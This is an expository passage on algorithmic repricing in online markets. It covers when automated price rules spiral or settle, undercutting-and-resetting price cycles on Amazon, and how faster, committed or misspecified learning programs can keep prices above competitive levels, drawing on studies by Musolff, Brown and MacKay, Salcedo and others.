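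When a rule tracks several rivals at once, the loops overlap, and checking them one at a time can mislead. Chen and colleagues mention a repricer called Sellery that can match the average price. Suppose three sellers each charge 1.2 times the average of the other two, or 0.6 times one rival's price plus 0.6 times the other's. The loop between any two sellers has a product of 0.36, and a loop through all three has a product of 0.216, both below 1. Yet if all three start at $100, they move to $120, then $144, and keep rising.

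The general test puts all the multipliers in a matrix, with a row for each seller and a column for each seller whose price it might track. The spectral radius of this matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks a particular pattern of prices without otherwise changing it. In the example, the pattern is three equal prices and the factor is 1.2. If all sellers update together, prices settle from any starting point when the spectral radius is below 1. For two sellers, the spectral radius is the square root of the product of their multipliers, so this test agrees with the earlier one.

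Row totals can sometimes also show whether prices settle, without calculating eigenvalues. If no multiplier is negative, the spectral radius lies between the smallest and largest row totals. Prices therefore settle if each seller's multipliers add up to less than 1, and the spectral radius is above 1 if every seller's total is above 1.

Real sellers don't all update together, and they sometimes react to old prices. Computer scientists have the same problem when many processors work on parts of one calculation without waiting for each other. Chow, Frommer and Szyld (2020), in *Asynchronous Richardson Iterations*, restate the standard result for such systems. The values settle for every starting point and every order of updates, even with out-of-date information, if and only if the spectral radius is below 1 when every entry in the matrix is replaced by its absolute value. The result assumes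 that every participant keeps updating and that very old information eventually drops out of use. Most pricing rules follow rivals up and down, so the matrix has no negative entries, and a market that settles when sellers update together will also settle when they update in any other order.

### Tracked offers, order of moves and rounding

A small setting can still change the path of prices completely. The choice of which offers to track probably matters most, because a single seller with a fixed price is enough to limit the prices set by every program that tracks the lowest offer. The cheapest used copy of *The Making of a Fly* cost $35.54 while the new ones cost millions, so neither program can have been reacting to the lowest price across all copies. If both had done so, and the used price had not changed, profnath would have charged $35.48 and bordeebook $45.08.

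The seller with the lowest offer can also change after each price change. The multipliers then switch from one column of the matrix to another, so the analyst has to repeat the test for each arrangement or trace the prices step by step. Rules can change with the price level too. In one example that Chen and colleagues plot, Amazon seemed to match the lowest price when it was above about $9 but to charge slightly more when it was below that.

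The order of moves determines the final price when the product is exactly 1, as with the two copying programs that ended at either 60 or 90. When the product is below 1, the order affects only the prices along the way. The slower program limits how quickly prices change. Even if Bordeebook had checked prices every minute, the spiral would still have advanced once a day, because profnath changed its price once a day. If each had taken five minutes to respond to the other, the 51 rounds from $134.97 to $23.7 million would have taken about eight and a half hours. The platform can also add a delay. Chen and colleagues saw old prices briefly reappear on Amazon's pages after a change, and Amazon told sellers that a new price could take up to 15 minutes to reach all its systems.

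Rounding to whole cents can stop a spiral that the test predicts. Suppose one seller charges 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charges 0.2% more than the first. Multiplying 0.9983 by 1.002 gives about 1.0003, so prices should rise. But if the first seller starts at $10, the second charges $10.02, and the first calculates $10.003 and rounds it to $10.00. Both prices then stop changing. If the first seller starts at $100, the same rules raise prices by about three cents a round, and they keep rising. An owner who tested these rules only on a cheap product would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

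Because prices are in whole cents, a market with price limits must also eventually settle or cycle. Between $12 and $20 there are 801 possible prices, and so 641,601 possible pairs for two sellers. If the sellers take turns in a fixed order and their rules depend only on current prices, some pair must eventually recur at the same seller's turn, and the path then repeats. An analyst who has both rules can find out whether the market settles or cycles by running them until this happens.

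## Choosing a rule when rivals are choosing too

An owner who foresees that two undercutting rules will drive prices to the floor can pick a different rule, and so can the rival. Their choice of rules is then a single game, like the one in the earlier three-rule table.

Researchers studied such price wars before repricers were common. Around 2000, the online bookseller Books.com used a program that set its prices slightly below the lowest of Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) simulated markets of such programs, which it called pricebots. In one simulation, five sellers with zero costs kept switching to whatever price would earn them the most until a rival next changed its price. A quarter of buyers checked one seller, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five, so the cheapest seller attracted 65% of buyers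 and the most expensive only 5%. The programs undercut one another until the price was about 0.02. At that price, serving 65% of buyers earned no more than serving 5% of them at the monopoly price of 0.5, so one seller went back to 0.5 and the undercutting started again.

These programs didn't look beyond the next price change. But Maskin and Tirole, in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988), had already shown that firms that do look ahead can end up in similar cycles. In their model, two firms take turns setting prices, the cheaper one serves the whole market, and each reacts only to the other's current price. In their worked example, demand is 1 minus the price, costs are zero, and prices move in steps of a sixth. The firms undercut each other until the price reaches zero. Both then want prices to rise, but the first to raise its price loses the next sales to the other, so the firm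 whose turn it is chooses at random whether to wait. If the firms are very patient, it stays at zero with a probability of about 0.3 and otherwise raises its price to 5/6.

Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle. The same example has another equilibrium in which the price settles at the monopoly level of 1/2, because each firm expects that cutting its price would start a price war. Knowing demand, costs and the order of moves is therefore not enough to predict whether prices will cycle.

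### What a repricer's menu allows

Ordinary repricers can't follow the strategy in Maskin and Tirole's cycle, because they have no option to wait a random time or cut the price straight to cost. The appendix to Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* covers the repricers on a 2022 list of the best tools for Amazon sellers, plus two others that were common when he collected his data. All offered an undercutting rule, and most offered a resetting rule.

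Owners in Musolff's model can choose from three pricing rules. A fixed price stays the same whatever the rival charges. An undercutting rule goes one step below the rival's price until it reaches a minimum. A resetting rule also undercuts, but jumps to a maximum when the next cut would bring the price to the minimum or below. Owners choose a rule, meet a rival, and then choose their minimum and maximum prices. The two sellers take turns setting prices, and the cheaper one gets all the sales. The worked numbers below come from an earlier draft of the study, and the proofs are in the published appendix.

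Suppose demand is 20 minus the price, costs are zero and prices are whole numbers. A monopolist would charge 10 and earn 100 per period. If two undercutters both have a minimum of 10, they end up charging 10 and earning 50 each. But if A lowers its minimum to 9, B stops at 10, and A serves the whole market at 9 and earns 99. B then has the same reason to lower its minimum to 8. The previous section took minimum prices as given, but when owners choose them, they undercut each other's minimums until the price is at cost or one step above it.

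When two resetters compete, one can gain by holding its price fixed. Suppose B's minimum is 4 and its maximum is 16. A can hold its price at 5 by entering 5 as both its minimum and its maximum. B's next cut would take it to 4, so it jumps to 16 and stays there as long as A stays at 5. A sells 15 units and earns 75 every period, more than it could earn in a cycle. B then does better by lowering its own prices. Musolff proves that when the undercutting steps are small, the only equilibrium between two resetters is again to price at cost.

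A cycle can continue if one seller resets and the other undercuts. In the model, an undercutting rule has no maximum price, so when the resetter jumps to 16, the undercutter follows to 15 instead of staying at 5.

### The cycle between 16 and 4

In the draft's equilibrium for this market, the resetter chooses a maximum of 16 and a minimum of 4. After it jumps to 16, the undercutter charges 15, the resetter 14, and so on until the undercutter reaches 5. The resetter's next price would be 4, so it returns to 16. The undercutter sells at 5 for one more period and then moves to 15.

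Over the 12 periods of the cycle, the cheaper seller's profits total 1,065, or 88.75 per period. The undercutter makes the sales in seven periods and the resetter in five, so on average the undercutter earns about 50.4 per period and the resetter 38.3. With later profits discounted slightly, the draft's figure for joint profit is 88% of the monopoly level. In a Maskin-Tirole cycle for the same market, the figure is 50%, because the price falls all the way to cost and stays there until one firm raises its price.

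The resetter chooses how long the cycle lasts. With a longer cycle, it loses sales to resets less often, but prices move further from the profitable level of 10. It would earn 37.6 per period if it reset one round earlier and 37.4 if it reset one round later.

The undercutter's minimum affects the outcome even though its price never gets that low. If the minimum were 4, the resetter could stop cycling, hold its price at 3 and earn 51 per period. With a minimum of 3, the resetter would have to hold its price at 2 and would earn only 36, so it keeps cycling. Any minimum from 0 to 3 therefore gives the same cycle.

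As the price falls from 15 to 5, it averages exactly 10, the monopoly price. To find out when this happens in general, Musolff treats the fall as smooth and assumes that a reset costs a fixed delay, k. Let u be the top of the cycle, l the bottom, and π(p) a monopolist's profit at price p. The resetter's best cycle satisfies:

π(u) = π(l) = (total profit during the fall) ÷ (u − l + k)

Extending the cycle at either end raises average profit as long as the profit earned at that end exceeds the average over the whole cycle, including the delay. In the most profitable cycle, the highest and lowest prices therefore earn equal profits. If the profit curve is symmetric around the monopoly price, these two prices are equally far from it, so the average price during the fall is the monopoly price. Straight-line demand with a constant unit cost gives such a curve, but other forms of demand may not.

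In the example, the monopoly price is 10, k is 1, and the condition becomes 4h³/3 + h² = 100, where h is the distance from 10 to either end of the cycle. The solution is about 3.98, so the smooth cycle runs from about 14 down to 6. It is shorter than the cycle with whole-number prices, but the average price is 10 in both. That average leaves out the delay during a reset. With whole-number prices, counting the extra period at 5 lowers the average to 9.58.

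The price is above 10 for about half of the fall. A lower price in those periods would benefit buyers and raise the two sellers' combined profit. The sellers accept these prices because starting high delays the next reset.

### How many owners choose each rule

An owner who doesn't know what rule the next rival will use has to choose a rule with the whole population of sellers in mind. The draft illustrates this with an undercutting tool that costs 5 and a resetting tool that costs 27. Sellers with fixed prices pay nothing for software and set their prices at random between 0 and 2. The table shows an owner's profit after software costs, based on smooth-cycle profits of 51.46 for the undercutter and 42.07 for the resetter.

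| Owner's rule | Rival has a fixed price | Rival undercuts | Rival resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 6.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Undercutting | 13.66 | −5 | 46.46 |
| Resetting | −8.34 | 15.07 | −27 |

If one seller undercuts, the other does best by resetting, and vice versa. For two particular sellers, it is therefore an equilibrium for either one to undercut while the other resets. Both would rather be the undercutter, who earns 46.46, than the resetter, who earns 15.07, and the model doesn't specify how two strangers would settle which of them should reset.

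If all owners face the same uncertainty, the equilibrium is a mix in which undercutting and resetting earn the same on average. With a share g of undercutters and the rest resetters:

−5g + 46.46(1 − g) = 15.07g − 27(1 − g)

This gives g = 73.46 ÷ 93.53, so about 78.5% of sellers are undercutters. About 34% of randomly matched pairs contain one seller of each type, and their prices cycle around 10. Prices in the other 66% end at cost, so the average price across all pairs is about 3.4.

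Each owner can expect to earn about 6.04 after paying for software, slightly less than the 6.33 that each of two fixed-price sellers would have earned without it. But no owner can gain by being the only one to return to a fixed price, because a fixed-price seller earns nothing against either kind of repricer.

In this model, cheaper undercutting software lowers the average price, while cheaper resetting software raises it. Amazon's free tool, for example, undercuts but doesn't reset. If undercutting is free and resetting still costs 27, the share of undercutters rises to about 84%, and 27% of pairs cycle. If resetting is also free, the share of undercutters falls to 55%, and almost half of the pairs cycle.

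Musolff also studied how a market might reach the mix. In the draft's simulation, 50 sellers start with fixed prices. One seller at a time may switch to whichever rule does best against the current population. Sellers don't foresee how others will react, and they occasionally choose at random.

The first sellers to switch choose undercutting. When two sellers with fixed prices compete, the lower price averages 0.67. If an undercutter replaces one of them, it charges just below the other's price, which averages 1. Early adoption therefore slightly raises the average lowest price, to about 0.75 when a quarter of sellers undercut. As more sellers switch, undercutters meet each other more often and drive prices down to cost. By the time 52% of sellers undercut, the average has fallen to 0.65, just below where it started.

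At that point, resetting becomes profitable. It gains a seller 42.07 when the rival is an undercutter, so a 52% chance of meeting one covers the tool's extra cost of 22. Price cycles then appear, and the average price rises towards 3.4. A fall in prices after sellers adopt repricers is therefore weak evidence that prices will stay low, though the size and timing of the later rise depend on the numbers chosen for the example.

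### Price changes on Amazon

Musolff used data from a repricing company to measure what happened when real sellers adopted these rules. He ran event studies, which follow the same offers before and after a change and adjust for price movements that all offers share on a given date. One of these studies produced the published price falls of 16.93% for adopters and 9.67% for the market.

The order of the changes supports the idea that most adopters were undercutting. On the day a seller turned on the repricer, its price was about 7% lower and its share of time in the Buy Box was 5.7 percentage points higher, but the Buy Box price had hardly moved. The rest of the market took time to follow, with the Buy Box price 1.4% lower after five days and about 9% lower after 60.

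It is less clear that adopters gained. Musolff had sales and cost figures for only 4,035 offers, and sales and profits on these seemed to fall after the seller turned on the repricer. He warns that these sellers aren't typical, since reporting costs to the repricing company suggests unusual sophistication. Even so, the result gives little support to the model's assumption that owners move to more profitable rules.

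By contrast, adopting a resetting rule eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4% in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, according to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. When Musolff included crowded markets, the effects on competitors were weaker and less clear, perhaps because many of those competitors didn't use repricers.

The resetter's highest daily price jumped by about 13% at once, but competitors' highest prices had barely changed after 30 days and were about 8% higher after 90. In the model, an undercutter follows a reset at its next move. Some real competitors may have changed prices by hand, or needed time to revise their minimum and maximum prices. The timing is consistent with resets raising prices, but the model's mechanism alone does not explain the delay.

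An event study can also mislead if sellers turn on a resetting rule just when prices are about to rise anyway. The earlier draft used a comparison closer to an experiment. The repricing company's system sometimes became overloaded, mostly because of activity on unrelated products, and failed to carry out scheduled resets. Competitors' prices were 1.2% higher and Buy Box prices 1.9% higher on days when the resets happened than on days when they failed. These are the effects of single resets, so they needn't match the 11.4% increase that followed months of resetting, but they make it more likely that resets caused at least some of that increase.

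Some sellers time their resets for hours when they have few sales to lose. In a typical daily cycle in Musolff's appendix, the price jumps between 2 and 5 a.m. Chicago time and drops sharply later in the morning. The vendor Informed offers to reset prices automatically in the period with the fewest past sales.

Cycling was still rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricer. Musolff's detection program counted an offer as cycling only if it went through at least four cycles in a row, each with at least seven price steps between two peaks of similar height. It found exactly one cycling offer on a product 1.49% of the time. In theory a seller can't cycle alone, so some of these cases must be noise or involve a partner the program missed. But when at least one offer was cycling, two were cycling 35% of the time, far more often than if the program had been detecting only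 unrelated price movements. The strict definition also misses many real cycles, so the true share is probably higher.

This is far from the 34% of pairs that cycle in the worked example. But the example's software costs are invented, so we can't tell from the gap whether Amazon was still moving towards such a mix or would never reach it.

### More sellers, less sensitive buyers and other rules

Assuming the cheapest seller takes every sale, even a small price cut captures the whole market. In the running example, a small cut has much less effect. If A holds its price at 90 and B undercuts it by 1, A still earns 4,005, compared with 4,050 if both charge 90. A loses so little by letting B stay just below it that it has no reason to start a cycle, so prices can stay high without resets.

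Musolff tests this in an appendix, where a seller's demand is 40 minus 8 times its own price plus 6 times its rival's price. A cycle is an equilibrium only if each undercut is larger than 0.17, an amount that reduces the rival's sales by about 5%. With smaller undercuts, the resetter prefers to stay near the monopoly price. Buy Box sales are far more sensitive to price than demand in this example, so Amazon seems to be well within the range where cycles are possible.

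Adding sellers makes cycling harder. Suppose two undercutters and a resetter all track the lowest price. When the resetter jumps, the undercutters keep reacting to each other and never raise their prices to follow it. With two resetters and one undercutter, the appendix describes a possible cycle between 0 and 17, though the market also has other equilibria. In this cycle, the undercutter raises its price only after both resetters have raised theirs. A seller with a fixed price can also disrupt the cycle. If one charges 8 in the worked example, a reset to 16 brings the undercutter up only to 7. According to the earlier draft, the median product had eight offers, though usually far fewer were competitive.

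The cycle also depends on the undercutter having no maximum price, but Amazon's own tool lets sellers set one. Against the resetter with settings of 16 and 4, an undercutter with a maximum of 5 would stay at 5 and earn 75 per period instead of about 50. The resetter would earn nothing until it changed its settings. Adding this one setting is enough to break the equilibrium, so the model's forecast for a real repricer depends on exactly which settings its owner can use.

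Amazon may also share the Buy Box among several sellers. The Sling's *How Algorithms on Amazon “Look to Raise Prices 24/7”*, an opinion piece, argues that when Amazon rotates the Buy Box, a seller can match a rival's price and wait for its turn instead of undercutting. It points out that vendors advertise settings to "avoid price wars" and to keep trying higher prices, though the advertisements don't show what prices result. The argument is plausible for sellers with equal prices. The article also claims that sellers can share the Buy Box this way at slightly different prices, which is harder to accept because Musolff finds that a 1% price cut takes many sales.

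Several repricers also offer a matching rule, which the model leaves out. Musolff notes that two sellers who match each other may quickly settle at the monopoly price. That price would stay flat and would be hard to distinguish from a competitive price without reliable cost data. A search for cycles would miss such a market, so the rarity of cycles on Amazon doesn't show that prices above the competitive level are rare.

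## What a faster or committed seller does to prices

In the running example, one seller with a matching rule is enough to bring both prices to the joint-profit level. Its rival can set prices without a repricer, as long as it knows that the first seller will match whatever it charges.

Suppose B sets its price once a day and A's program responds within seconds. Almost every buyer then sees A's response next to B's price, so B has to choose its price with that response in mind. How high B sets its price depends on A's rule.

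- **A can't respond.** If A also sets its price once a day, at the same moment as B, both charge the competitive price of 60.
- **A uses its best response.** A charges 45 plus a quarter of B's price. If B charges p, it sells 90 − p + (45 + p/4)/2 units, or 112.5 − 0.875p. B's profit is highest at a price of about 64.3, and A responds with 61.1.
- **A always matches.** Both charge p, and B sells 90 − p/2. This is the monopolist's formula from earlier, so B charges 90.
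- **A always prices 10% below B.** B sells 90 − 0.55p and charges about 81.8, and A charges 73.6.

| A's behaviour | Sales B loses by raising its price by 1 | B's price | A's price | B's profit | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't respond | 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Best response | 0.875 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 3,616 | 3,730 |
| Matches | 0.5 | 90 | 90 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
| 10% below | 0.55 | 81.8 | 73.6 | 3,682 | 4,217 |

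When A's price follows B's upwards, B loses fewer buyers by raising its price, so it charges more. With the 10% rule, A earns more than 4,050, its equal share of the highest joint profit, because B's higher price sends some of its customers to A. A discount of about 9.1% would be the best rule of this kind for A, but would raise its profit by only about 1.

The sellers don't agree on anything in any of these cases, and neither program learns. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (MacKay, 2022) therefore treats such price rises as a separate kind of harm from collusion. However, a matching rule that works has the same result for buyers as a monopoly.

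### Sellers that differ only in speed

The best-response case comes from a model in Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), in which one firm can change its price more often than the other. Let α be the share of the slow seller's period that remains once the fast seller has responded, weighted by how many buyers arrive. The slow seller maximises:

(1 − α) × (profit before the response) + α × (profit after the response)

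In the running example, B's price is then 900 ÷ (15 − α). If A responds halfway through the day, B charges about 62.1. If A responds within an hour and buyers arrive evenly, B charges 64.1, close to the 64.3 it would charge if A responded instantly. Responding within 90 seconds, as one vendor promises for its premium service, would therefore make little further difference against a rival that reprices once a day.

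B has little reason to catch up. If it bought equally fast software, both prices would return to 60 and B would earn 16 less a day, not counting the cost of the software. Brown and MacKay conclude that firms end up with different speeds when they can choose them. In their own example, one of two equally fast firms would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slower.

They also collected 3.6 million hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers changed prices at all hours, a third changed them once a day, and the other two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the fastest retailer made about 0.8 more changes than usual to its own price over the next three days, an increase of 13%. The second-fastest made about 0.3 more, an increase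 of 34%.

Faster retailers also charged less. Identical products cost about 7% more at the second-fastest retailer than at the fastest, 10% more at the one that repriced daily, and 28% and 33% more at the two that repriced weekly.

The order of these prices fits the model, but the size of the gap between them is harder to explain. In the running example, the slow seller charges only about 5% more than a rival that responds instantly, and in Brown and MacKay's example it charges 20% more. Part of the gap probably has other causes, such as slower retailers having customers who care less about price. Brown and MacKay compared different pack sizes to check for differences in shipping and distribution costs, and concluded that these weren't the main cause. Their test of reactions counts price changes but not whether prices rose or fell, so it can't confirm that the fast retailers were choosing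 best responses.

They then fitted a model to the data and compared it with a simulated market where all five retailers set prices simultaneously. Unequal technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These figures depend on the model being right, because nobody observed the same retailers with equal speeds.

Assad and colleagues found that prices rose after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. Brown and MacKay note that in markets with two stations, this happened only when both had adopted. That suggests collusion or commitment by both stations more than a difference in speed. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay cite a closer test, in which a legal settlement stopped one petrol retailer from quickly observing and reacting to its rivals' prices. Byrne and colleagues found that the unequal speeds raised prices.

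### Adding commitment to speed

A seller that uses its best response needs no commitment, because it would choose the same price if it decided again each time. A matching rule does need commitment, because once B has set its price at 90 for the day, A would gain 506 by undercutting it instead of matching. If B expects A to do this, it won't charge 90. Economists studied the same kind of commitment long before repricers, in shops' guarantees to match any lower price. Such a guarantee looks generous to customers, but it also gives rivals less reason to cut prices, because a cut will win them few new buyers.

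The later paper models a firm with both speed and commitment. The fast firm chooses an opening price for each period and a rule for responding to its rival. These stay in force unless the firm gets a chance to change them, which may happen at the start of each later period. The slow firm understands the rule and cares only about its profit in the current period, which rules out ordinary tacit collusion.

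Commitment without speed reverses the sellers' roles in the running example. If A commits to a price and B can choose its own in response, A charges 64.3 and B charges 61.1. Prices rise, but A earns less profit than B.

With both advantages, A can choose a target price for each seller. If B charges its target, A charges its own. If B charges anything else, A immediately switches to its best response to B's price. B can always earn 3,616 by ignoring its target and charging 64.3, so A must choose targets that give B at least that much. The best targets for A are about 95.6 for B and 86.9 for itself. At those prices, A earns about 4,425, while B still earns only 3,616.

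Brown and MacKay call this a coercive equilibrium, because the threat of a quick price cut forces the slow firm to charge more. B's price is even higher than a monopolist's, since A profits from customers who leave B. Together the sellers earn slightly less profit than the 8,100 they would earn at 90, and buyers are also worse off than at 90. In the paper's example, where products are closer substitutes, the fast firm's price is 93% above the competitive level and the slow firm's is 115% above. With ten slow rivals, prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

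The result also gives platforms a reason to care which sellers get fast software. In the same model, a platform that cares only about sellers' combined profit gives one seller full commitment and a large speed advantage, but not the largest possible, because extreme coercion reduces combined profit. A platform that sells its own products and cares only about its own profit gives itself the maximum of both. A platform that values buyers' interests as highly as profits allows neither commitment nor a speed advantage.

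### When both sellers commit to rules

If both sellers can commit, speed no longer gives one of them an advantage, but prices can still stay high. Suppose each charges 20 plus three-quarters of the other's price. By the test for two linear rules, prices settle at 80, and each seller earns 4,000. If A replaced its rule with a fixed price p, B's rule would leave A with sales of 100 − 0.625p, and A's best fixed price would again be 80. The same is true for B, so neither seller gains by changing its rule alone.

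But Brown and MacKay show that suitable linear rules can support almost any pair of prices in this way, so the result is little help in predicting which prices will emerge. It does rule out the forecast that both sellers will use best-response rules and settle at prices of 60, because A could then earn slightly more by fixing its price at 64.3 and letting B respond.

Salcedo (2016) argued for a much narrower prediction in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, which circulated from 2015. He studied firms that commit to algorithms for a time, can discover each other's algorithms, and occasionally get to revise their own. He found that under certain conditions, every equilibrium eventually brings the firms' joint profits close to a monopolist's.

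A two-day example in Salcedo's slides shows the reasoning. Each firm earns 2 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. The first firm starts with the low price and then copies the second firm's price from the day before. The second firm knows this rule when it chooses its own. Let m be the chance that the first firm revises its rule overnight.

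- If the second firm charges the low price on both days, it earns at most 1 + (1 − m) + 3m, or 2 + 2m.
- If it charges the high price on the first day and the low price on the second, it earns at least 0 + 3(1 − m) + m, or 3 − 2m.

The second option is better if m is below 1/4. A copying rule that is unlikely to change soon therefore gives the rival a reason to raise its price, even if the rival plans to undercut later. In Salcedo's full model, the process continues as each firm gets further chances to revise. The result holds only when buyers arrive often and revisions are rare.

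Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call the practical relevance of this result controversial, because each firm must be able to decode the other's algorithm while that algorithm stays unchanged. Decoding may be the easier of these two conditions to meet. If a rival's rule reacts only to a seller's current price, the seller can learn it by trying each possible price once. Lamba and Zhuk's *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (2026) argues that the cost of this learning rises no faster than the number of prices. A rule that depends on hidden conditions, such as stock levels, would be harder to decode.

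A bigger problem is that Salcedo's limiting case assumes firms revise their rules so rarely that they care almost entirely about what happens before the next revision. Lamba and Zhuk calculate that, at an interest rate of 5% a year, a firm gives equal weight to profits before and after the next revision only if revisions come once in 20 years on average. With five revisions a year, about 99% of the weight falls on profits after the next revision, and a wide range of outcomes is possible again.

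Lamba and Zhuk still expect high prices. They consider only equilibria in which each seller responds only to its rival's current algorithm, and prove that at least one seller eventually earns nearly a monopoly profit or more. They exclude other equilibria as unrealistic because those require sellers to hold very specific beliefs about long sequences of revisions. This is a reasonable argument that high prices are likely, but it doesn't prove that they are inevitable.

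### If the slow seller ignores the rule

None of A's rules raises prices if B keeps charging 60. With a matching rule, A also charges 60, and both sellers earn the usual 3,600. With a rule that prices 10% below B, A charges 54 and earns 3,564, while B earns 3,420. The coercive rule loses money for A whenever its response is delayed. If A opens each day at 86.9 and takes an hour to drop to 60, A loses about 30 a day.

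A's rule can influence B even if B doesn't understand it. Suppose A prices 10% below B, and B tries 61 for a day instead of 60. B's profit rises from 3,420 to about 3,443, because A's price rises too. If B keeps moving its price in whichever direction increases profit, it will end up near 81.8. Brown and MacKay simulated a slow firm that adjusted its price this way against a fast firm whose response was in force for 70% of each period. The slow firm's price reached its target, which was above the competitive level, after about 20 periods.

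This works only if B waits for A's response before judging the experiment. If B checked while A was still charging 54, the higher price would seem to have reduced B's profit. The type of rule also matters, because with the coercive rule, a seller that changes its price in small steps would stop at 64.3, where its profit peaks, and never discover that it could earn as much at 95.6.

B might also understand the rule and refuse to follow it. By staying at 60 when A prices 10% below it, B gives up 262 a day and costs A 653. If this persuaded A to match B's price instead, B would earn 368 a day more than by accepting the 10% rule, so a day of refusal could pay off quickly. The slow firm in Brown and MacKay's model never tries this, because it ignores future profits. Brown and MacKay show that coercion can still be an equilibrium when the slow firm looks ahead, but it may no longer be the only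 one.

A's owner may also be tempted to override the rule. With B at 81.8, dropping the 10% rule for a day gains A only 67, far less than dropping the matching rule would. If B then stopped trusting A and expected only best responses, A's profit would fall to 3,730 a day, which is 320 less than with matching and 487 less than with the 10% rule. A promise to stay 10% below B is therefore easier to believe than a promise to match, though with ordinary repricers an owner can break either by changing a setting. Vendors tell sellers to "set it and forget it", and an owner who follows that advice keeps to the rule mainly because they aren't paying attention to it.

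## Programs whose picture of demand leaves out their rivals

Some pricing programs estimate demand from the seller's own records instead of following a fixed rule. Such a program fits a straight line to past prices and sales, charges the price that would earn the most if the line were accurate, adds the result to its data and repeats. The line leaves out rivals' prices, so the program treats any change in sales that a rival causes as random noise.

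One practical reason to leave rivals out is that sellers on large platforms often know little about demand or about their many competitors' strategies, as Bichler and colleagues point out. Some researchers also hoped that the omission was harmless. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, describe a conjecture that a one-seller model captures the effects of competition anyway, because its data come from a competitive market. Whether the model does so depends on how the sellers' prices have moved together.

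### The slope the seller sees

Suppose both sellers in the running example charge 60 and sell 60 units each. The next week both happen to charge 70, and A sells 90 − 70 + 35 = 55 units. In A's records, sales fell by five units when its price rose by 10, or half a unit for each 1. But if B had stayed at 60, A would have sold only 50. B's price rise added five units to A's sales, but A's program attributes the whole change in sales to A's own price.

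Let r be the change in B's price, in A's data, for each increase of 1 in A's price. When A raises its price by 1, it loses one unit directly and gains r/2 units from the change in B's price. With enough data, A therefore estimates that it loses 1 − r/2 units for each increase of 1 in its price.

A seller that believes it loses b units for each 1 has no reason to change its price when its sales equal b times the price. At that point, the extra 1 it would earn on every unit just balances the revenue it expects to lose. If both sellers charge p, each sells 90 − p/2, so prices settle where:

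90 − p/2 = (1 − r/2) × p, or p = 90 ÷ (1.5 − r/2)

| r | Estimated loss of sales per 1 | Price | Profit for each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 45 | 3,038 |
| 0 | 1 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 72 | 3,888 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 90 | 4,050 |

The programs settle at the competitive price, as conjectured, if the two prices have moved independently, because r is then 0. They settle at the joint-profit price if the two prices have always moved together by equal amounts.

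When both programs charge 90, each one's forecast is correct. A's line predicts sales of 45, and A sells 45. The line predicts a profit of 3,797 at a price of 67.5, which is less than A earns at 90, so A doesn't try the lower price. A would actually earn 4,556 at 67.5, because B would still be charging 90.

These high prices don't depend on any threat of retaliation. If B cut its price to 67.5, A's program would detect weaker demand and, with the same slope estimate, gradually lower its price to 82.5. It would do the same if buyers lost interest in the product. Learning programs can also keep prices high by punishing price cuts, but that requires some information about the rival, which these programs lack.

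Light and Wang (2026) studied sellers that test two prices against each other and fit a line to their own results. Under certain conditions on demand, each ends up charging what it would charge if it expected rivals' prices to respond to its own. In the running example, that expected response is r. The expectation is correct if B does react at once with its best response. B's price then rises by a quarter of any increase in A's, so r is 0.25 and A charges 64.3, the same price the slow seller chose earlier when it knew its rival's rule in full. The expectation is wrong only when the prices moved together for some other reason.

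### Starting prices that decide the outcome

Cooper and colleagues analysed two sellers that repeatedly estimate demand this way. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020), in the online appendix to a study of their own, summarise the results as three cases, which can be checked in the running example:

- **Each seller knows its true slope and estimates only the intercept, its sales at a price of zero.** Prices converge to the competitive level. With the slope fixed at 1, r can't distort it, and both sellers charge 60.
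- **Each knows the true intercept and estimates only the slope.** Prices converge to the joint-profit level. If both charge p, each sells 90 − p/2, and the only line from 90 through that point has a slope of one half. Both sellers then charge 90.
- **Neither knows either number.** The outcome depends on the starting prices and can be above or below the competitive price.

A three-week history is enough to show the third case. Suppose A charges 82, 62 and 72, while B charges 82, 72 and 62. A sells 49, 64 and 49 units, so its program estimates that raising the price by 1 loses 0.75 units. B's figures give the same slope, and both programs calculate a best price of 72. Since 72 is also the average of each seller's past prices, charging it again doesn't change the slope, and without random changes in demand both sellers charge 72 forever.

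This history was chosen to produce that result. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, studied a more natural start, in which sellers first charge independent random prices and then let their programs take over. Because the random prices are unrelated, r starts at 0. But if both sellers started around 50, both programs calculate that a higher price would be more profitable. Their prices rise together, which makes r positive in both sets of data.

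Baek and colleagues prove that prices end above the competitive level if the sellers' average starting prices are similar enough and are either both above or both below that level. With two sellers, these conditions hold for at least a quarter of the possible pairs of averages. They also calculate the final price when both sellers start around the same average, the random variation is very small and the programs run for a long time. In the running example, starting around 50 leads to a final price of 90, and starting around 75 leads to 75. Prices followed the same pattern in simulations with different products and non-linear demand, based on demand estimates for rental housing in Greater Boston.

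### Price experiments that fall into step

A program can make this error without fitting a line. In the main study by Hansen and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), each seller's program treats every price as a separate option. Using a method called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), it scores each price by its average profit so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried prices, then charges the price with the highest score. A monopolist using UCB in a stable market would eventually find the best price.

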